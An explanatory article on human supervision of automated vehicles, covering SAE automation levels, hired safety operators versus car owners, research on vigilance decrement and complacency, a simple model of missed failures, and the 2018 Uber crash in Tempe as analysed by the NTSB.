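# Human supervision of automated vehicles: hired safety operators, car owners and their crash records

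## Who supervises an automated vehicle and what the job involves

A person supervising an automated vehicle watches it steer, accelerate and brake by itself, and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. In a test car, the supervisor is an employee whom the developer has trained for the job. In a private car with a feature such as Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the supervisor is whoever is driving. When a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel gets stuck, staff in an office respond.

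Hired operators and car owners do overlapping work under very different conditions. Operators are paid, trained and monitored by an employer, while owners have a driving licence and pay a monthly bill. If hired operators have kept test cars out of trouble, it matters whether this was due to having a human at the wheel or to how that human was selected, trained and checked, because owners provide only the human at the wheel.

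### Partial automation and automated driving systems

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (driving anywhere that a typically skilled human could). For supervision, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed. The human does the rest, which includes spotting pedestrians, judging whether the car will respond, and taking over without notice. From Level 3 up, the system is called an automated driving system and does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop by itself if nobody does. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash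 less often than people* (2026), a release from the US insurers' road-safety institute, Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist, so the practical comparison is between Levels 2 and 4.

In SAE International's simplified chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving" when a Level 2 feature is on, even if your feet are off the pedals, but not when a Level 4 feature is on, even if you are in the driver's seat.

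SAE International classifies a Level 4 prototype as Level 4 even though its operator must watch the road constantly and be ready to take the wheel, as a Level 2 driver must. This is because levels are based on what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, which no set of tests can measure. The hired operator temporarily substitutes for a safety function that nobody has yet proven.

A test operator and a car owner can supervise a vehicle in the same way, on the same road, under different rules. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers test drivers for Levels 3 to 5 but not Levels 1 and 2. In draft rules from January 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2026) also excluded cars with only driver assistance from its definition of a test vehicle. Neither covers owners,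 who supervise far more cars than test operators do.

The level also determines whether the system or the driver limits the system's use to suitable conditions. A system's operating domain is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must detect the limits of their domain and not operate beyond them. Level 2 systems don't have to do this, so the driver decides when to switch them on or off.

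A regulator can quickly change where a driverless fleet may operate, but it has no comparable control over an owner's decision to turn on partial automation in a construction zone. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, off the state's freeways after trouble in construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its US markets, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported.

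### Five arrangements

The most cautious arrangement puts two employees in a test car. One sits at the wheel, ready to steer or brake. The other sits alongside, usually with a screen that shows what the software has detected, takes notes, and can speak up if there is a hazard or their colleague's attention drifts. Uber used two-person crews until it cut them to one person, some months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The supervised fleets of 2026 described below had one person per car.

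A lone operator sits in the same seat and has the same powers, but has no colleague in the car. Developers now treat this arrangement as a temporary stage. California requires them to start with a safety driver and log 50,000 test miles in light vehicles before driverless testing, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. In Las Vegas, Uber and the Hyundai-backed developer Motional offered rides with a human at the wheel from March 2026, then announced on 2 December that they were removing the driver, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Uber's other partners, Nuro and Lucid, had operators in their Bay Area test cars from December 2025 and removed them on 24 November 2026, De Boer wrote in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*. Uber was returning to a business it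 had abandoned after the Tempe crash, Maxwell noted in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (2026).

All of the cars in Tesla's Californian service have a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Tesla presents the service as a robotaxi with a supervisor, but the state classes the rides as chauffeured, like a limousine firm's, because of that driver, as Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) explained.

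In Austin, Texas, Tesla used a third arrangement, in which an employee monitored the car from the front passenger seat. This monitor can stop the car but cannot steer it, so the role helps only when stopping is the right response. In January 2026 Tesla began to run some cars with nobody in front. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'*, reported that the monitors were following in chase cars. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be driving unsupervised, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. It is harder to tell whether the monitors have gone completely. Tesla had more than 1,500 automated vehicles registered in Texas in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), but registration records don't show who is in each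 car. In October, Understanding Robots could be sure only of the 158 Cybercabs then registered, which are two-seaters that Tesla builds without a steering wheel or pedals.

The owner of a private car supervises it from the driver's seat, with access to all the controls, and is neither employed nor selected for the job. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Version 15, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, did not change that duty, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed to a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, who must still watch the road under the company's fine print. Mukherjee, Kumar and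 Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that owners are legally and morally responsible for supervision but lack the training, information and clear role they need to do it. After a Tesla hit a patrol car in October 2026, the California Highway Patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

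SAE International strictly separates remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant employee advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. For example, if the car stops for an object in its lane, the employee might see on camera that it is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, the employee steers and brakes. The industry's guidance treats the remote assistant as an adviser, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. An assistant gets involved when something prompts a call for help, so remote assistance is a poor substitute for a supervisor when the software doesn't detect its own mistake. Waymo, with 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities by The Straits Times' count, is the largest American operator of cars with no human driver aboard. Under California's new rules, police can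 cite the company for a moving violation when nobody is driving, as Rodriguez reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

Hired operators have a common template, a voluntary best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that includes Toyota, GM and Ford (AVSC, 2019). It covers selection, basic training, training on the automated system, first drives on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation. The baseline for selection is three years' driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019). Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the best practice also makes safe operation of the vehicle the operator's sole responsibility, which an owner driving children to school could hardly promise. The table's entries for hired staff reflect such guidance and ordinary employment, though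 companies differ in how strictly they apply the guidance.

| | Two operators in a test car | One operator | Monitor in passenger seat | Owner of a private car | Remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | One can steer and brake; the other warns | Can steer and brake | Can stop the car | Can steer and brake | Advises; steers only in remote driving |
| Selection | By employer; AVSC baseline of three years' driving | Same | By employer | Driving licence | By employer |
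| Training | Classroom, simulator, track and road | Same | Employer's own course | No mandatory course | Employer's own course |
| Monitoring | Colleague and employer | Employer, often by cabin camera | Employer | The car's own sensors | Employer |
| Shift limits | Employer's rules | Employer's rules | Employer's rules | None from an employer | Employer's rules |
| Pay | Wage | Wage | Wage | Owner pays: $99 a month for Tesla's system | Wage |
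| Sanctions | Dismissal; prosecution after a grave error | Same | Dismissal | Fine or prosecution | Dismissal |
| Responsibility | Company, plus the person at the wheel for negligence | Same | Chiefly the company | Owner, as driver | Chiefly the company |

Car owners are penalized for failing to supervise only if a police officer notices, whereas an employer with a camera in the cabin can check on its operators every day. In November 2026, a police officer in Ottawa saw a Tesla driver asleep at the wheel, and the driver received a C$490 penalty, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*.

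### From watching to acting

Supervising an automated car has five steps: watching the road, watching the system, noticing when the car deviates from what the road demands, deciding whether to step in, and acting. An ordinary driver watches the road and acts, and with practice the two become a single response, such as braking when brake lights come on ahead. The supervisor must also watch the system, whose workings are partly hidden. A car that has detected a cyclist may behave exactly like one that hasn't until it needs to slow down.

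A supervisor may have only a few seconds to intervene when an automated car fails to brake. Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, towards a stationary truck. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. A gentle stop, at 2.5 metres per second squared, takes 80 metres, and an emergency stop, at 7, takes about 29. Someone driving manually starts to brake at 80 metres or earlier. At that distance, the supervisor cannot yet tell whether the car is braking a little late or has failed to detect the truck. An emergency stop must begin at least 29 metres from the truck, so the supervisor has 51 metres, or roughly two and a half seconds, to notice that the car isn't braking, decide what to do and get a foot onto the pedal. On a wet road, the emergency stop takes longer, which leaves less time to react. The calculation also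 assumes that the supervisor is watching the road, and attention declines over long uneventful stretches.

Test operators and Level 2 owners cannot rely on a warning, because they may not get one, and have to find errors themselves. A Level 3 user has to be receptive to warnings, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring. It gives the example of a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having watched the phone.

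A safety operator who takes over early avoids danger but doesn't find out whether the software would have coped, which is the purpose of the test. Waiting would show whether it could, but at some risk. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who had learned to steer or brake in anticipation, take over early, and rely on tips from their peers about where the software went wrong. The temptation for a car owner, who isn't running a test, is to leave the system on because it is convenient.

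When a human supervisor steps in, the result is usually a disengagement, which is any event that ends automated driving, whether the human or the system switches it off. A Level 2 system must disengage as soon as the driver asks. A Level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has stopped safely or a driver has taken control. Swerving to avoid a collision and routinely returning to manual driving at the end of a run both count as disengagements, so the number of disengagements is a poor measure of danger. The number also depends on the rules for handing over control. Tesla's software used to return control to the driver immediately when it met certain errors, but Hurd reported that by January 2026 it kept trying to recover instead. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York that month with no human takeovers, the software recovered from two such errors, which would have been disengagements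 under the old rule.

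## Why watching automation is hard, and how much a supervisor helps

Two tendencies can make a supervisor less attentive than the stationary-truck example assumed. Vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects rare events the longer they keep watch, and it sets in within a single drive. Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Complacency comes from the trust people develop through experience with the system, so even a well-rested operator can be complacent at the start of a shift. Shorter periods at the wheel might reduce vigilance decrement but would do little to reduce complacency.

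### Vigilance decrement

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether drivers get worse at spotting hazards the longer they monitor an automated car. Their 22 young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and held its speed by itself. They watched for vehicles stopped at intersections and pressed a button on the steering wheel when one was in a dangerous position, a hazard the automation could not detect. By the end of the drive they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The participants also described the task as difficult and stressful.

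Giving supervisors more to do could help if they lose attention because they are bored, but it would make matters worse if the watching itself wears them out. Greenlee's team compared the two explanations in a follow-up study with 60 drivers, described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). The simulated car travelled through fog at 60 miles an hour. Every two or four seconds a stopped vehicle came into view for a third of a second, and about one in 19 of these jutted 15 inches into the lane. Drivers caught fewer of the dangerous ones when vehicles appeared more often, and when they could not predict which side of the road the next would be on. Both results favour exhaustion over boredom. Most of the decline in detection came between the first ten minutes and the second. False alarms fell too, so part of the decline may have been a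 growing reluctance to press the button.

Hazards in that simulator arrived about once a minute, far more often than a usable car fails, and ordinary driving seldom involves judging a 15-inch overlap in a third of a second. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed published driving studies and found that their tasks had little in common with the classic vigilance decrement. Evidence from real roads therefore deserves more weight. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan while doing a detection task. According to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the decrement was larger with partial automation than in manual driving and varied significantly between the cars. That variation is encouraging because it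 suggests that a car's design affects how fast its driver's attention fades.

Tiredness adds to the problem. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, drifted into sleep more often and reacted more slowly when supervising than when driving manually. Steering apparently helps keep a tired person awake. Someone alert enough to drive safely may therefore be too sleepy to supervise, whether they are a hired operator or a car owner.

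### Automation complacency

Complacency is harder to demonstrate, since an experiment has to give people time to get used to a system. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people take turns as safety driver for a total of 25 laps of a route in Sydney. At a busy T-junction, a cabin camera tracked which way each person's head pointed, and the researchers compared this with the pedestrians and vehicles that the car's sensors detected. They classed attention as low on ten laps and observed that it declined as people grew more used to the technology and more confident in it.

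This is weak evidence. A head can stay still while the eyes move, and the researchers' sorting method divides any set of laps into two groups, so it would have labelled some laps "low" whatever the drivers did. Growing familiarity with the junction could also have produced the pattern. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work provides better support. It found that more automation improved routine performance, but operators were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong.

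### Not looking, not expecting to act, and acting late or wrongly

A supervisor can fail by not looking, as the Uber operator in Tempe did. The temptation to look away is strong even without a phone. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. In automated mode, the participants looked at the car's display for long periods, although the researchers had given them no other task. A Level 3 user is allowed to look away, so the study mostly shows where people look when they don't have to watch the road.

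*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, who all worked at Volvo Cars, reports the most informative experiments on people who must keep watching. The 106 participants were also Volvo employees, but none were test drivers or worked on automation. Each supervised a car that followed another vehicle around a test track, mostly at 70 kilometres an hour. The car drove almost perfectly for half an hour, and then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Participants could also have glimpsed the object through a curve 14 seconds before reaching it. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car travels 58 metres in three seconds. An emergency stop on a dry road takes about 27 metres, so participants had roughly 1.6 seconds to start braking. They could also steer around the object.

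In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one for nearly 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the balloon car appeared. In this experiment, the car braked by itself. Only six people steered away, five of them after the braking had begun.

The researchers then removed the automatic braking and tried to improve the supervision. Sixteen people read a two-page manual about their responsibilities and received warnings whenever they looked away too long. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, yet five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, and all five had their eyes on the path ahead for the last five seconds. The car had drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes earlier, which gave them a hint that it could fail, but six of the 16 had let it drift.

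In the last experiment, 60 people had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects in the road. Half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got no reminders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the two experiments without automatic braking, 21 of 76 people (28%) crashed.

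Most of the 16 who crashed after the training said they had realized too late that they needed to step in. Several had assumed that the car would deal with the obstacle, as it had dealt with everything else. Across both experiments, people who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings afterwards, so those who had hit the balloon may have reported high trust to explain why. In the final five seconds, 38% of those who crashed after the training looked away from the path at least once, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Most people who crashed were looking where they should have been, so a camera that checked only their eyes would not have detected a problem.

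The 28% is not an estimate for real roads. Participants knew they were in a study, a backup driver was in the car, and some said hitting the target had probably not been dangerous, a belief that would give them less reason to brake. On the other hand, they had been supervising for only half an hour, while an owner may have had months of faultless driving and come to expect that the car will respond by itself.

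Acting late is a separate problem, and it occurs even when drivers know that the car will not help. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in four simulated urban drives at 30 miles an hour, two by hand and two with the automation on and their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them that the system could not respond to any hazard. The drivers looked at pedestrians and oncoming cars about equally early in both modes. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, they started to brake or steer an average of 0.6 seconds before the crossing began if they were driving manually, and 0.4 seconds after it began if they were supervising. For the other hazards, they responded 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when supervising. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres in one second, which can determine whether it stops short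 of a pedestrian or hits them.

Trust cannot easily explain that delay. Drivers probably lost some of the time moving their hands and feet back to the controls. The instructions may account for more of it. The researchers asked participants to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, and a driver who follows that request will wait to see whether the pedestrian steps out. Attention also had little time to fade, because the drives lasted only nine minutes and a hazard appeared about every minute. Lee and colleagues cite another experiment by Greenlee's team, in which supervisors and manual drivers detected hazards about equally well overall, but the supervisors' performance declined more steeply over 40 minutes.

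A driver who takes over promptly can still steer poorly. Lee and colleagues also cite Navarro and colleagues, who found that drivers steered less steadily around an obstacle after taking over from automatic steering, and Louw and colleagues, who found that drivers swerved harder after automation than in manual driving.

### The arithmetic of supervision

All of these failures can go into a single probability. If F is the number of system failures per mile and M is the probability that the human misses or mishandles one, then the number of unmitigated failures per mile, U, is

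U = F × M

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses this product to treat the car and its supervisor as one system. M is an average over failures of very different difficulty. A car that drifts slowly towards a kerb on an empty road gives its supervisor plenty of time to react, whereas people in the Volvo track tests had less than two seconds to begin braking.

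An unmitigated failure need not end in a crash, because the road may be empty or another driver may get out of the way. Interventions can also cause crashes of their own. A supervisor who brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there may be hit from behind, and one who grabs the wheel may swerve into the next lane. Some interventions are accidents in themselves. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla owners described switching off Autopilot unintentionally while nudging the wheel to prove that their hands were on it. A driver who doesn't notice this may be in a car that nobody is steering. A fuller formula is therefore

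crashes per mile = (F × M × c) + (N × h)

where c is the share of unmitigated failures that end in a crash, N is the number of interventions per mile, and h is the probability that an intervention causes a crash. N is usually larger than F, because careful supervisors often take over when the car would have coped. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an operator takes over every 100 miles and that one takeover in 10,000 causes a crash. That makes one crash per million miles from the supervision itself.

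### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

An improvement that lowers F may raise M, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. Koopman and Osyk argue that this can make a supervisor's job harder as the software matures. When a car fails every few minutes, its supervisor stays alert. Later it fails rarely enough for attention to drift but often enough to be dangerous, and they consider this the worst period for road testing. The danger falls only when the car is nearly as safe as a human driver without supervision, or can detect its own failures early enough to warn someone who isn't paying full attention.

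In a hypothetical example, a developer's car fails once every 1,000 miles and the operator misses one failure in 1,000, which gives one missed failure per million miles. The developer then improves the software until it fails only once every 10,000 miles, but the operator, who now has much less to do, misses one failure in 50. That gives one missed failure per 500,000 miles, twice the earlier rate.

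| Illustrative case | System failures per million miles | Share missed or mishandled | Unmitigated failures per million miles | Failures the supervisor catches per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 999 |
| Improved software, break-even | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Improved software, less attentive supervisor | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 98 |

The combination is equally safe if M rises by the same factor by which F falls. If failures become ten times rarer, it gets safer only if the share of failures the supervisor misses rises less than tenfold. A better system should also prompt fewer takeovers, and so fewer crashes caused by takeovers, which shifts the balance somewhat in its favor.

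Even in the worst row of the table, the supervisor catches 98 failures out of 100, so these figures are no reason to remove supervisors. Koopman and Osyk conclude that a developer who relaxes supervision because the software has improved may be doing so at the worst time. Before a test programme uses public roads, they want it to show that its supervisors are alert enough to respond in time, that they handle failures adequately, and that the car's failures are of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise.

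### How fast misses rise

The argument depends on how steeply M rises, and Koopman and Osyk used hypothetical curves to illustrate the argument. Measuring M on the road requires counting both the failures that supervisors caught and the ones they missed, but when a supervisor takes over early, it is unclear whether the automation would have failed. Waymo has used simulation to estimate how many contacts its operators averted, but that count alone does not give the miss rate.

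The closest laboratory test is in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, where Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. Participants missed hazards at more than twice the rate when 4% of the clips contained one than when 50% did. Misses also increased when hazards fell from 10% of clips to 1%, and warning people about the effect beforehand did not remove it. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that people overlooked even the most hazardous scenes more often when hazards were rare.

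A doubling is modest by the break-even condition, though, because hazards had become 12.5 times rarer, so missed hazards per clip still fell about sixfold. If supervisors of automated cars behaved like this, better software would make the combination of software and supervisor much safer, and the twentyfold rise in the illustration would look far too pessimistic.

The experiment's results may not carry over to supervising an automated vehicle. Participants judged clips without relying on a machine to handle the hazards, so the experiment leaves out complacency. Its hazards were also far more common than failures in a mature test car. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a failure every 10,000 miles is one every 333 hours, or about one in eight weeks of full-time driving. No experiment described here had failures nearly that rare. The rise in misses was also much smaller when participants weren't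 told after each clip whether they had been right. A supervisor gets similar feedback all day, seeing after each uneventful mile that there was nothing to do, so the larger effect is probably the relevant one.

The long gaps between failures may also weaken Koopman and Osyk's argument. At 30 miles an hour, even the original software in the table fails only once in 33 hours. If a supervisor stops expecting failures after a quiet afternoon, they are already complacent by then, and further improvements to the software would reduce their attention very little. In that case, most of the rise in M happens early, as failures go from every few minutes to every few hours, and later improvements are nearly all gain.

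There is also a limit to how much worse a supervisor can get, because the share of failures missed cannot exceed 100%. A supervisor who misses 28%, as in the Volvo experiments, can get at most 3.6 times worse, so software that fails a tenth as often would reduce unmitigated failures even if the supervisor missed every one. A supervisor who misses one in 1,000 could get a thousand times worse. The risk that worse supervision will cancel out better software is therefore greatest with the best supervisors, and a company with an excellent record of interventions has the most to lose by assuming that it will continue. For inattentive car owners, the larger worry is that they already miss a large share of failures.

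Laboratory results may overstate how well supervisors perform. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that its participants saw many failures, met no traffic and had few distractions, which could have made them faster than drivers on real roads, though the simulator's lack of motion and sound may have slowed them down. None of the takeover experiments above tested career safety operators, so their results apply more directly to owners than to the professionals whose performance Koopman and Osyk discussed.

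### What could hold misses down

Attention alerts reliably got the Volvo participants to look at the road, but did much less to change their belief that the car would act. Half an hour of classroom instruction also did little to change that belief, and one earlier mistake by the car was not enough to dispel it. These results count against simple remedies, but they do not rule out longer training in which people repeatedly practise taking over.

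Knowing where to expect trouble looks more promising. Drivers in Greenlee's study caught more hazards when they knew which side of the road to check, and the safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed already exchange tips about where their software goes wrong. An operator on a fixed test route can learn these places and tell the next shift. An owner can learn where the software goes wrong on a regular commute, until an update changes its behavior.

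Limits on working hours should help with sleepiness, but they are less likely to prevent the vigilance decrement, because the decline in Greenlee's follow-up was already visible in the second ten minutes. Taken literally, that finding means employers should rotate people between watching and other work several times an hour, which is possible with two people in the car but impractical with one.

A second person could also catch what the first one misses. If two observers each missed one failure in 50, independently of each other, both would miss the same one only once in 2,500 failures. Real crews will do worse, because two people who have watched the same car behave well for weeks are likely to share the same mistaken confidence. The person without a steering wheel also has to warn the other in time to act.

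An employer can also tell operators to take over at the first sign of doubt. This instruction lowers M, because the operator no longer waits for proof that the car has failed. It also raises N, so it is worth giving only if the extra takeovers cause fewer crashes than they prevent.

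## The fatal Uber test crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone inside and looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates serious transport accidents without assigning legal fault. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the crash and how Uber trained, equipped and checked its operators.

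Unlike car owners, Vasquez was trained and paid to supervise the vehicle. Most of the other safeguards an employer can provide were missing or barely used, so the crash is a test of how much training and pay achieve without them.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, travelling at about 44 miles an hour in the right-hand lane.

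| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Class changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
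| 1.2 | Class changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving ends | Steers left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 miles an hour | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its type and past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. So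 for about four seconds it predicted no collision while she walked towards the car's lane.

Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block. Its training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The company was relying on its operators to cover a known gap in the software.

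Uber's software also relied on the operator for emergency braking. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking with a very sudden onset, the software waited one second. The wait was meant to filter out false alarms and let the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. After the wait, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software registered the emergency.

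### How long an attentive operator would have had

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The upper figure assumes the operator could have seen her from the radar's first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead with nothing blocking the view. The car was then finishing a bend, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The lower figure therefore starts 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. Tempe police had found that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop it from 44 miles an hour in 2.1 seconds. Subtracting that braking time leaves 3.5 seconds for the upper figure and 1.8 seconds for the lower.

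That subtraction is cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact at the start of the straight, and an emergency stop takes about 22 metres, so an operator could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

The situation also did not require a complete stop. Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of the 20 simulations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. An operator who braked hard at the same moment could have expected similar results.

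An attentive operator might still have responded late. The NTSB considered how an attentive driver would have responded, but in the simulator study by Lee and colleagues, supervisors responded up to about a second later than drivers. The visibility test was also easier than the operator's task. A police officer spotted a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres away, but the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for.

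Even so, 2.6 seconds is a second more than participants had in the Volvo track tests, where 72% avoided the obstacle. Uber also required its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which saves time. The board seems right to conclude that an attentive operator would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

### A trained operator with a good record

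Vasquez had joined Uber in June 2017 and completed at least three weeks of training in the classroom, on a closed course and on the road, with a written test and a driving test. She had driven this route 73 times in automated mode since then, so inexperience does not explain the crash. Her managers had never reprimanded her, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so an operator could earn it without anyone checking whether they watched the road.

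The NTSB measured where the operator looked during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the board concluded she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles an hour to travel a third of a mile. It happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

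The operator's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash. The car did not reach public roads until about 9:19, so fading vigilance during the drive cannot explain why the show was on. Complacency built up over earlier trips is a more likely explanation. The board described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true if dozens of uneventful laps had led her to believe that the car could drive safely without her. Nobody can prove she believed this, but few people would look away for 26.5 seconds while steering a car themselves.

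The operator could still respond to alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after an alert warned her that automated driving was ending. But a three-second response is too slow when the software registers an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

### The safeguards around her

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. A private owner driving the same model by hand that night would have had this protection. In addition to Volvo's simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed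 significantly before hitting it. Volvo designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 miles an hour, so the Tempe car was at the edge of its range. Of all the missing safeguards, this one has the best evidence that it would have made a difference, and it did not depend on anyone paying attention.

Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator with a laptop, noting anything unusual. Vasquez began her training in that role, and Uber switched her to working alone on 25 October 2017. The company told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. A colleague busy with a laptop would not have watched the road continuously and might have missed Herzberg too. But a colleague would probably have noticed Vasquez streaming television for 39 minutes, so the second employee's main value may have been as a witness to the operator's behavior.

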